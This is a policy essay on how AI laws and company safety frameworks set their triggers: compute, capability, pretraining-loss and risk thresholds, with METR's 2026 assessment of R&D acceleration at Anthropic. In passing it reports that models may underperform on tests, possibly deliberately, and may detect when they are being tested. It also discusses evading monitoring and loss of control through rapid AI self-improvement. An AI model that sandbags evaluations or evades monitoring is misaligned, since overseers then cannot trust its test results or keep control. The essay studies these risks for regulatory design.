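Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the company's training-compute figures would put it at some competitive disadvantage, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone could miss some highly capable models, and that relying on it had left the Hugging Face attack, which involved OpenAI's models, outside the rules. Outsiders can't easily check his claim about the attack because the leading labs usually keep their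 training compute secret, and he said Anthropic could not see other developers' figures.

The secrecy also undermines one of the best arguments for compute thresholds, which is that an outside party with the chip records could verify the number. Until December, even people who follow the industry closely overestimated Claude's training compute, and anyone relying on their estimates could easily have assumed that the state laws covered models that fell outside them. A regulator without the records has to trust the developer's own count. Bommasani and colleagues warn about laws that let each company decide for itself whether it is covered, because an earlier AI law in New York suffered from widespread "null compliance".

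The revenue conditions in the American laws do not catch models that the compute threshold misses, because they apply only to developers that have already crossed that threshold. A company with $20 billion in revenue might have three powerful models, each trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations. None is a frontier model, so the company is not a frontier developer, whatever its revenue. If it then trains a fourth model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, it becomes a large frontier developer and has to publish a safety framework, but the framework has to cover only the fourth model. The other three may be just as dangerous, and the company can release them without the reports that the law requires for a frontier model.

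Anthropic is probably in the second position. "Most" allows for some models above the line, and Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong commenter, thinks the figures are consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models having exceeded it. If he is right, California's law still applies to Anthropic as a company but doesn't cover many of its models. A company may choose, with good reason, to apply its framework to all its models, but the ones the law leaves out are then protected only by company policy.

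Nesov also estimates roughly how quickly the rest could follow. He supposes that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and guesses that training methods that became available in 2026 cut the compute needed to about a third. A new model as capable as Fable 5.0 would then need about 10²⁶ operations, which is the threshold in the American laws. These figures are one commenter's guesses, but if they are right, any further gain in efficiency would put models of that capability outside those laws.

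Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, the tenfold cut would offset only about 15 months of progress. A capability that needed 10²⁶ operations in June 2026 would fall below the new threshold around September 2027. The FRONTIER Act would make it harder for officials to respond, because it would let them raise the compute threshold but not lower it.

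### Too many models above the line

A compute threshold can also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will have passed each threshold by the end of 2028.

| Threshold | Median forecast | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ (EU) | 165 models | 103 to 306 |
| 10²⁶ (California, FRONTIER Act) | 81 models | 45 to 148 |

Training gets cheaper even when nobody improves the method. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing a dollar buys doubles about every two years. At that rate, a $70 million training run would cost about $17.5 million after four years, and many more companies could afford one. A model that was exceptional when legislators set the threshold may by then be ordinary, but its developer will still have to go through tests designed for the most dangerous models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks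 AI trends, reached a similar conclusion from its own projections. Regulators will have to cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

The same compute threshold can miss dangerous models and cover harmless ones because developers differ in efficiency. In 2028 an efficient company might train a dangerous leading model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations while a less skilled one uses 2 × 10²⁶ on a mediocre model. The law would then cover only the mediocre model. Raising the threshold to 3 × 10²⁶ would exempt that model but still leave the dangerous one uncovered, while lowering it to 5 × 10²⁵ would cover both, along with many others.

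Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that moves with the largest training run, for example by covering every model within a factor of ten of it. That would consistently cover 14 to 16 models a year. This is a sensible way to limit a regulator's workload, but it relies on the assumption that danger depends on how close a model's training compute is to that of the largest run. If the largest run grows from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸, the threshold rises from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷, and a new model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ is no longer covered, even if it can do everything that worried the regulator the year before. Applying the threshold would also require knowing the size of the largest run.

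Kumar and Manning's April 2025 forecast may be too high. If other developers' models also used less compute than outsiders believed, fewer models will pass each threshold. The revenue tests also help limit how many companies are covered, since 81 models could come from a much smaller number of large companies. But like any added condition, these tests make missed triggers more likely.

Revenue thresholds may also exempt the wrong firms. A laboratory that has spent $10 billion on AI but sells almost nothing would not count as large under either California's law or the FRONTIER Act, though it could be using a very capable model internally. Bommasani and colleagues advise against general tests of company size for a similar reason, citing DeepSeek, a small Chinese company whose models became very influential.

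### What the count leaves out

Even an accurate count covers only part of what makes a model capable. In 2024 Heim and Koessler argued for counting only the first large training run, because later training usually added about 1% to the total and at most about 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. But they cited estimates that improvements made after the first run can be worth as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute. If a model's first run takes 5 × 10²⁵ operations and later training adds 1%, the legal count rises to 5.05 × 10²⁵, but the model may perform like one trained with between 2.5 × 10²⁶ and 10²⁷. Counting later training, as the EU and California do, doesn't make the count proportional to capability, but it is still better than ignoring it, especially now that developers put far more compute into reinforcement learning.

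The thresholds also don't count the compute used to run a model after training, which is sometimes large. Many recent models do better on hard problems if they can work for longer before answering, and a user can run many copies at once. Two customers could therefore get quite different abilities from the same model, with the same legal status, depending on how much they spend. Bommasani and colleagues list the shift in compute from training to running models as one of the developments that have made training compute a worse guide.

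Distillation causes a different problem, because a small model trained on a larger one's answers gains much of the larger one's skill with a fraction of the compute. California's definition counts training that the developer applies to "a preceding foundation model", which does not clearly include the compute used for a separate, larger model. The EU's recitals count compute used to generate synthetic data, which includes some of the larger model's compute. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 explicitly covered models distilled from a frontier model if the training compute cost more than $5 million.

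Finally, a law has to decide what counts as one model. A finished system may combine the results of several training runs, sometimes by different organisations. Treating each run separately could leave every one under the threshold. Adding up all the compute that contributed serves the law's purpose better, but a company that adapts somebody else's model may not know how much compute went into it. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a provider's duties for it only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This exempts thousands of small adaptations, but compute is a very poor guide to whether a modification removes a model's safeguards, since even a small one can do so.

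### Whether a first filter is enough

Heim and Koessler accept most of these criticisms and reply that compute should only be a first filter. It identifies models that deserve a closer look, and tests of their capabilities are then used to determine which precautions developers need to take. They compare this to how the US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant has passed a set concentration before starting a full risk assessment. A cruder proxy should trigger duties that are cheaper to meet and less final. Bommasani and colleagues similarly say that compute should not be used alone and that, if lawmakers use it at all, it may work best as a cheap initial screen.

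Using a compute threshold as a first filter and tests as a second is a good answer to the complaint about false triggers. If the law covers a harmless model, the developer pays for some tests and paperwork, and the tests can then show that the model needs nothing more. This approach is a much weaker answer to missed triggers, because a dangerous model below the threshold never reaches the tests.

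Suppose the compute line catches 60% of dangerous models and the tests that follow detect 90% of those, so that together they find 54%. Perfect tests would raise that only to 60%. Lowering the line until it catches 95% of dangerous models would raise it to about 86%, even with the same imperfect tests. A first filter therefore has to be broad, and how broad depends on what the next step costs. Under Kumar and Manning's median forecasts, lowering the American line to 10²⁵ would add 84 models by the end of 2028. If testing each one costs $2 million (the dollar figures here are invented), the change would cost $168 million. If catching a dangerous model in time avoids a $1 billion loss, the lower line is worthwhile as long as it has better than about a one-in-six chance of catching one more. But if every model above the line needed precautions costing $50 million, the same change would cost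 $4.2 billion and would have to catch more than four additional dangerous models.

SB 53 mostly fits the first-filter idea, since its duties are largely to assess, publish and report. Its 10²⁶ threshold looks too high for that purpose, because the duties are light compared with the possible losses and the revenue test already exempts small companies from the heaviest ones. The EU's lower threshold suits the idea better. EU officials can also designate models that fall below it, but they have to notice those models first, and developers below the threshold have less reason to send them information.

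The FRONTIER Act uses the same 10²⁶ threshold to limit an emergency power. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, with provisional orders lasting up to 45 days. But it defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model, so the Secretary could not suspend a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, however strong the evidence. A compute threshold makes sense for tests because testing every model would be expensive. An emergency order already requires the Secretary to make a finding about the particular model, and the developer can challenge it at a hearing, so the threshold does little to prevent needless orders and could block a necessary one.

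The threshold could hurt the developers it seems to protect. According to the summary from Trahan's office, the emergency section would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on these grounds. Read literally, that rule would not cover a model below the threshold, so officials who feared such a model might use a blunter power without the bill's expiry dates or hearing, such as the export controls they used against Anthropic in June 2026.

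## Defining and measuring dangerous AI capabilities

A compute threshold applies to a model based on how much computation its training used, regardless of what the model can do. A capability threshold applies when a model has a specified ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. AI companies' safety policies mostly use capability thresholds. These relate more directly to the danger than a count of operations does, but someone has to turn a short description into a measurement and then decide what to do about the result.

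AI that automates AI research is a good example of how hard it can be to define and measure a dangerous capability. OpenAI and Anthropic have both defined it numerically, and in 2026 an outside group spent eleven weeks trying to measure it.

### Two definitions of automated AI research

Models that can do AI research could create a feedback loop by speeding up the development of better models, which then do the research faster still. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the harm as progress so fast that the company's oversight could no longer find and reduce new risks, including the risk of losing control of the AI system. The framework has a High and a Critical threshold for the ability to do AI research.

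| Step | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Harm feared | Self-improvement starts to accelerate before safety and security work is ready | New risks appear faster than people can find and reduce them |
| Capability named | Help equal to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant | Fully automated AI research |
| Test | None named | A "superhuman research-scientist agent", or the time a generational improvement takes |
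| Pass mark | Compared with the same researchers in 2024 | One-fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, kept up for several months |
| Decision | Tighter security | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

OpenAI's example of a generational improvement is the step from its o1 model to o3, and an improvement of that size would have to take only about four weeks to meet the threshold. The framework doesn't explain how to recognise an equal step between other models, how many months count as "several", or how to tell whether a research agent is superhuman, so two people could agree on every fact about OpenAI's progress and still disagree about whether it had sped up fivefold.

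Anthropic's policy looks for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, and its mark is a twofold speed-up.

Critics of the fivefold mark object that OpenAI would reach it too late, after years' worth of progress that could take only a few months. Suppose the pace jumps overnight to five times the 2024 rate and "several months" means six. By the time the condition is met, OpenAI has made progress that would have taken 30 months at the 2024 rate, or about six and a half steps like the one from o1 to o3. Even more progress accumulates if the speed-up is gradual. If the pace rises steadily from one to five times the 2024 rate over a year and then holds for six months, OpenAI makes five and a half years of progress in 18 months.

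In the same gradual case, the pace doubles after three months, when only about four and a half months of progress have been made. But confirming the doubling takes time. If Anthropic waited for six more months of data, it would have made nearly two years of progress in total by then, because the pace would have kept rising.

OpenAI's other Critical test, the superhuman research agent, is supposed to give earlier warning. It is hard to rely on because the framework gives no way to test for such an agent, and a model that does research better than the best humans may already be driving the acceleration. The best argument for a high threshold is that halting development is expensive, and a company that had promised to halt at a twofold acceleration might do so because of a good year or a lucky run of new methods. A low threshold makes more sense for less expensive responses, such as tighter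 security or telling the government.

The framework also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the rival, and determine, by its own judgement, that the change doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. These terms may change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI had begun rewriting the framework by August 2026.

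### What METR could measure at Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR staff, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and looked at internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the main figures.

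METR relied publicly on Anthropic's capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. METR's central estimate was that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Anthropic's threshold of two falls within that interval, so this measurement can't settle whether the company has passed it. OpenAI's threshold of five is far above it. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR's overall judgement was "around twice", and it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

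The result also depends on which causes of acceleration count toward the threshold. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If only AI's share counts, a speed-up of 1.9 falls to about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), which is below the threshold.

The choice of baseline can matter even more. Progress on the public version of the index had already sped up by 90% in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. If Anthropic followed the same pattern, a pace 1.9 times METR's baseline would be about 3.6 times the pace before April 2024, and about 2.2 times the pace over the whole of 2024, OpenAI's baseline year. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's index uses mostly private benchmarks and its scores don't match the public ones, as the reference page *Epoch AI* explains. Even so, a threshold set at a "twofold" speed-up is incomplete without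 a starting period.

METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and it saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). But most of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers. Research also involves choosing which question to work on and noticing when a result is wrong, and these could remain slow even if a model improved quickly at tasks with clear answers.

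Outsiders can't check all of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of the redacted evidence could also plausibly be interpreted in several ways. In the contract theorists' terms, METR could observe the acceleration but not fully verify it to anyone else. METR's assessment is better than relying on Anthropic alone, but a regulator who had to defend an order in court would need more.

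METR also reviewed Anthropic's own report on these risks in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and read the assessment and Anthropic's policy to mean that the company had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

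Part of the difficulty was that the most capable models were not public. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that there had been one jump and no lasting change of pace. Including Anthropic's internal models made that argument much harder to believe. A trigger that relies on released models would therefore detect an acceleration late, because the company can use a new model for research well before selling it.

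### Noise in a test score

A simpler threshold, such as a pass mark on a set of research tasks, avoids the argument about baselines. It has problems of its own, beginning with chance. Suppose a model would succeed on 80% of all the tasks that testers might choose, and they give it 50. The standard error of its score is

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 50) ≈ 5.7 percentage points.

About 95% of the time, the score will fall within two standard errors of the true rate, which here means between 69% and 91%. Halving that range takes four times as many tasks, and a realistic research task can take experts days to write and check.

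If the pass mark is 80%, this model will fall short about 42% of the time even though its true success rate is exactly 80%. Lowering the mark to 70% cuts that chance to 3%, but a weaker model with a true success rate of 65% would then pass about 28% of the time. If a company could run the test three times with fresh tasks and report only the lowest score, it would have an 80% chance of reporting a score below the original pass mark for the first model. So a threshold has to fix the number of tasks and attempts as well as the score.

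Combining many benchmarks reduces the noise but doesn't remove it. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 on its index, with a range of about 152 to 158. If the threshold were 155, it would be unclear whether the model had crossed it.

### When a test stops measuring

A test can also become too easy to measure further progress. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, was hard when it came out in 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, where guessing would give 25%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025, according to Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so even a model that knew every correct answer couldn't score much above 93%. The rise of less than four points between GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 therefore understates two years of progress.

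Testers can no longer use a saturated test, like the quick biology tests that Anthropic's models mostly pass, to distinguish a moderately dangerous model from a very dangerous one. Harder tests work for a while, but testers then have to decide what score on the new test matches the old threshold, and a company under commercial pressure has an incentive to choose a score that its model won't reach.

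### How much compute the model gets

A model's score also depends on how many tokens it can use. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models with different token limits for each task. It measured the length of its short cybersecurity tasks by how long a skilled person would need, then estimated the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the leading models, raising the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increased that length from roughly 2 hours to 14.

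The same models would have missed an 8-hour threshold at the smaller budget and met it at the larger one. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

The bias grows with difficulty because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI found that an agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps) typically uses thousands of tokens on work that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour of work and billions on a week of work. One simulated attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Some research projects take months, so a model that fails one on a small budget may have failed only because it ran out of tokens.

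This also affects speed-up thresholds. Newer models make better use of extra compute, so AISI's estimate of the recent trend in cyber ability was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. An evaluator who tested earlier models on the small budget and recent ones on the large budget would find an acceleration that came partly from the change of budget. One suggested repair for OpenAI's Critical threshold, to halt when models can complete research tasks that take a person two months, would also need to state the token budget.

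More compute doesn't always improve a model's performance. In AISI's tests of answers to health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual compute budget. Extra compute seems most useful where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program, as it can in much of AI research.

Models may also underperform on tests, whether or not they do so deliberately, so a low score is weaker evidence than a high one.

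### Safeguards for a capability nobody could rule out

Anthropic faced this uncertainty in May 2025, as it prepared to release Claude Opus 4. Its policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic had released every earlier model under ASL-2, which covered ordinary precautions such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests about weapons. ASL-3 was for models that could substantially help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

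Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 could do this. Its *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the stronger safeguards were required if a model reached the threshold, or if Anthropic had not yet shown that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic had shown this for its previous model but could not for Opus 4. It therefore applied ASL-3, its strictest safeguards to date, and kept the option of removing them if later test results were clearer.

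The safeguards included filters that checked the model's inputs and outputs for dangerous weapons advice, rewards for people who reported ways to bypass them, and more than 100 security controls. One control limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the model, whose files are so large that a thief would need a long time to copy them at that speed.

This was a sensible use of a doubtful test result. The filters would block some harmless questions and require moderately more computing, while wrongly treating the model as safe could have helped someone make a weapon. By the formula C/(C + L), a precaution with small drawbacks is worth taking against a large loss even when the loss is quite unlikely. The same rule would be much harder to follow if the response were to stop development, because tests are inconclusive for most advanced models and the company would have to stop nearly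 every time.

In its first policy, of September 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. The version in force when it released Opus 4 had no public definition of ASL-4, according to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was out of date because an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. It also said it had ruled out Opus 4 needing ASL-4. The promise, which Anthropic dropped before it came due, was one of the more useful in the original policy because it would have made the company commit to a definition before it had a model to sell.

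### Version 3 of Anthropic's policy

Version 3, from February 2026, made bigger changes, separating the steps Anthropic would take regardless of its rivals from those it thought the whole industry should take. It moved several of the strictest requirements into the second group, including the apparent promise to pause alone. Anthropic instead committed to publishing regular risk reports, some with outside review, and a list of safety goals that people could use to judge its progress.

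One reason Anthropic gave was that its evaluations often could not establish whether a model was dangerous, which made it hard to argue for drastic action inside or outside the company. Another was that governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped. It also thought that one company could not meet some of the highest security requirements without government help, and that pausing would not improve safety much if less careful developers continued.

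These difficulties are real, and METR's later experience strongly supports the first. But after the change, the decision rests on a judgement rather than a condition. Under the older wording, Anthropic had to apply the next set of safeguards if it failed to rule out a capability. Under the new wording, it can acknowledge that a model may have crossed a threshold and then argue in a risk report that the danger is still low. METR's review of the July models took that form.

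Some safety advocates concluded that if-then commitments had failed, because tests never clearly showed whether a trigger had been met and companies abandoned the actions they had promised to take. These advocates would have put the effort into laws that slow AI development directly. Defenders of the commitments reply that such laws had even less political support, and that a pause in 2023 would have sacrificed several years of useful safety research while preventing very little risk. The commitments have not produced a binding pause, as the critics say, but they did produce the ASL-3 safeguards, which Anthropic might otherwise have delayed until it was sure they were needed.

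OpenAI has applied its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a coming model called Astra might meet it. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it did, the first time the company had put a model at that level. OpenAI prepared stronger safeguards for the release, including monitoring that added about 20% to computing costs, by Constantin's account. The framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, so a company that has them ready in time may stop only briefly or not at all. That gives it a good reason to prepare early, but it also makes the halt requirement weaker than it sounds.

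### A limit on pretraining loss

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a different kind of measurement. A language model first learns to predict text, and its pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, using natural logarithms.

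Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that surprising new capabilities come mainly from better prediction, so developers could use loss to anticipate them before anybody knew what to test for. He expected "further transformative capabilities" at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70, along with more models that can detect when they are being tested. He proposed that developers agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the passage in full in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*.

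Loss has some advantages over a benchmark. Prediction has no obvious top score, so loss saturates much later, though nobody knows how low it can go. Developers calculate it anyway. It also falls when training methods become more efficient, which a compute threshold misses. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures for models going back to GPT-3.5, which put the company at some disadvantage because competitors could now see how its pretraining was going.

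Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

A limit set using the older trend would have seemed far off. GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876, which would have to fall by about another 0.19 to reach the middle of Pachocki's window. That would take more than eight years at the old rate but about 14 months at the new one. Models could therefore have reached the limit much earlier than anyone had planned for, as happened with the Bank of England's unemployment threshold.

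The sevenfold change doesn't mean that OpenAI's models were gaining ability seven times faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Most of the progress came from later stages of training. Mowshowitz also reports a suspicion, which he doubts, that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of the measurement, and he notes that OpenAI admitted its sample of text was small. As Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, so the 0.68 to 0.70 window is a guess about where to be careful.

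### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December and published the company's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

It leaves out what a model gains from reinforcement learning after pretraining. The following figures compare the loss of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) collects them from Kaplan's article.

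| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on capability. The capability scores come from a rival's private index, but the gap between GPT-4o and o1 is too large for the choice of benchmarks to explain.

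Kaplan next objected that developers could make the number worse without making the model worse, by changing how they train it or format the test. They could then stay within the limit while giving up almost nothing. He also feared that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026).

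The first objection rules out loss as the only measure. It applies less to Pachocki, who had also asked for "other measurements" and had listed progress outside pretraining as a problem. Kaplan suggested tracking loss together with a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Measuring that speedup raises the same difficulties METR encountered.

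In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that among open-weight models (those published for anyone to run) with the same loss, capability still rose 52% as fast as it did among the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies, which Ivanov does not assume, a limit on loss could at most roughly halve the pace of progress. The slowdown could be smaller if companies, with pretraining closed to them, put far more money into later training than they did in the period he studied.

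### Comparing one company's loss with another's

Loss is also hard to compare between companies because they split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,040, but one splits it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,600. Their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.65, so a shared limit of 0.70 would stop only the second model. Measuring loss per character would fix this, and OpenAI staff replied that such adjustments were easy. The companies would also need to test on the same hidden sample of text, since each now uses its own.

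Gaming is harder to fix. Larsen, Lifland and Westover, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, give an extreme case in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026). A developer could train a model never to produce the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any token containing a Z, which would make its loss infinite but barely reduce its useful ability. An auditor would spot that at once, but a subtler version could give one token in a thousand a probability so small that each one adds 100 to the total loss. This would raise the average loss by 0.1, which is equal to more than four years of progress at the pre-2026 rate.

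Larsen and colleagues still think a limit would be good if a competent third party applied it. Auditors could read the training code and data, and briefly retrain a suspicious model to see whether hidden ability came back. Some cases would remain unclear, because a company might have honest reasons to train on something other than predicting the next token.

They worry more that researchers would keep finding better training methods that they were not yet allowed to use at full scale. If the limit were later lifted, or someone stole the methods, progress could catch up very quickly. They think the delay would still be worth having unless the harm from the later rush outweighed the benefit of the extra time, but they would prefer a rule that slowed the research as well. They also find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for later training alone to produce a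 superhuman AI researcher. In that case the limit would not stop the feedback loop that OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds are about.

### Setting the threshold on risk itself

All these measures are proxies for the chance that a model will cause serious harm. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung consider whether to set thresholds on that risk directly. They define a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, and show that other industries have long used such thresholds. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

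Such a threshold makes people decide how much danger they will accept before they know which product it will affect. It also doesn't prescribe a safeguard that may soon be out of date. A company could meet it by making the model less capable, guarding it better, or waiting until society had better defences.

The risk of an AI catastrophe is hard to estimate. Aircraft engineers can test components and study millions of past flights, but nobody has comparable records for AI catastrophes. A company would also have a reason to produce a low estimate, and it could do so without obvious dishonesty by making small changes to its assumptions. Koessler and her colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help choose capability thresholds, and relying on the capability thresholds for most decisions.

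Suppose, for example, that a regulator accepts an added chance of 1 in 1,000 a year of someone using a model to release a biological weapon. If ten people a year would seriously try, the model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to each one's chance of success. If safeguards stop 99 of every 100 attempts to get the model's help, the model itself could add up to 1 percentage point, which becomes the capability threshold for those safeguards. The 10% chance of success in Karnofsky's example would be far too high.

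If 100 people would try instead of ten, the permitted figure drops to 0.1 points. The regulator can't learn how many people would try by testing the model, so it has to guess. Showing the calculation at least lets others see and dispute that guess, which a threshold of 1% or 10% alone would hide.

Automated research lacks even a rough calculation of this kind, because the harm depends on what faster progress leads to and whether oversight keeps up. In such a case, the choice between a risk threshold and a capability threshold can matter a lot, as the disagreement over Anthropic's July models shows. METR and Anthropic agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, so a risk threshold would not have required any action. But METR also thought the models might already have crossed the early warning threshold, so a capability threshold with a binding action attached could have required that action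 immediately.

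## Ways to write triggers that survive surprise

Any proxy for an AI model's danger can be wrong, but drafters can limit the damage when theirs is wrong. Lawyers, fisheries scientists and central bankers have worked out several ways to do this, and drafters can combine most of them in a single text.

### A number with a smaller power behind it

The simplest way to fix a trigger that is too narrow is to add a clause for dangers its numerical threshold doesn't measure. Meeting the threshold authorizes the full action, while the added clause authorizes only a smaller and shorter one, once an official finds a danger of similar severity.

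Keeping the second action small lets the clause remain worthwhile despite more mistakes. In the earlier example of 1,000 unlisted contingencies, an official with full powers saved an expected 25 a year, but each needless use lost 100, so one every four years cancelled the gain. A weaker power might save only 12.5 a year, but if each needless use lost 10, it would take 1.25 a year, five times as many, to cancel the gain.

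The World Bank's pandemic facility had something close to this arrangement. Its insurance paid nothing for the Ebola outbreak in North Kivu, but its discretionary cash window paid $50 million. In AI policy, ARI's *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance* proposes binding federal safety standards and a "residual emergency authority", which the government could use when the standards can't keep up with an imminent threat. A court would promptly review each use.

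The small action that a catch-all clause allows has to last until somebody can authorize a larger one. If a legislature needs 60 days to pass a law and the clause allows a ten-day halt, the public is unprotected for 50 days. Drafters should base the length of the action on how long the next decision will take, even if that is longer than they would like.

Drafters also have to decide whether an official may use the catch-all clause when a model scores just below the numeric threshold. If so, the threshold no longer protects anyone who relied on it. If not, a developer who has pushed a score just below the threshold escapes both it and the catch-all. A separate presumption against avoidance handles this better than a broader catch-all.

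Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to those listed, so "flood, storm, earthquake or other event" might not include a cyberattack. Putting the catch-all in its own clause and defining it by the harm reduces that risk.

### Clauses for conditions outside the tested range

Fisheries managers use a clause that applies when the assumptions behind a rule have failed, whether or not anyone has found a danger. Some fisheries set their catch limits with a formula, called a management procedure, that turns survey data into the next limit. Before anyone adopts the formula, scientists test it on many simulated fish populations that differ in whatever is uncertain, such as how many young fish survive. In each simulated year, the computer generates survey data with realistic errors, the formula turns the data into a catch limit, simulated boats remove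 that catch, and the remaining fish breed. After several simulated decades, the scientists count the populations that recovered. If 1,400 out of 2,000 did, the formula has a 70% chance of success, provided the real population resembles the simulated ones.

By 2011, southern bluefin tuna had fallen to about 5% of its unfished spawning stock. That year the commission that manages the fish adopted a formula with a 70% chance of rebuilding the stock to 20% of the unfished level by 2035. The formula set catch limits for three years at a time and could not change them by more than 3,000 tonnes at once. In 2019 the commission replaced it with one that aims for a 50% chance of reaching 30% by 2035.

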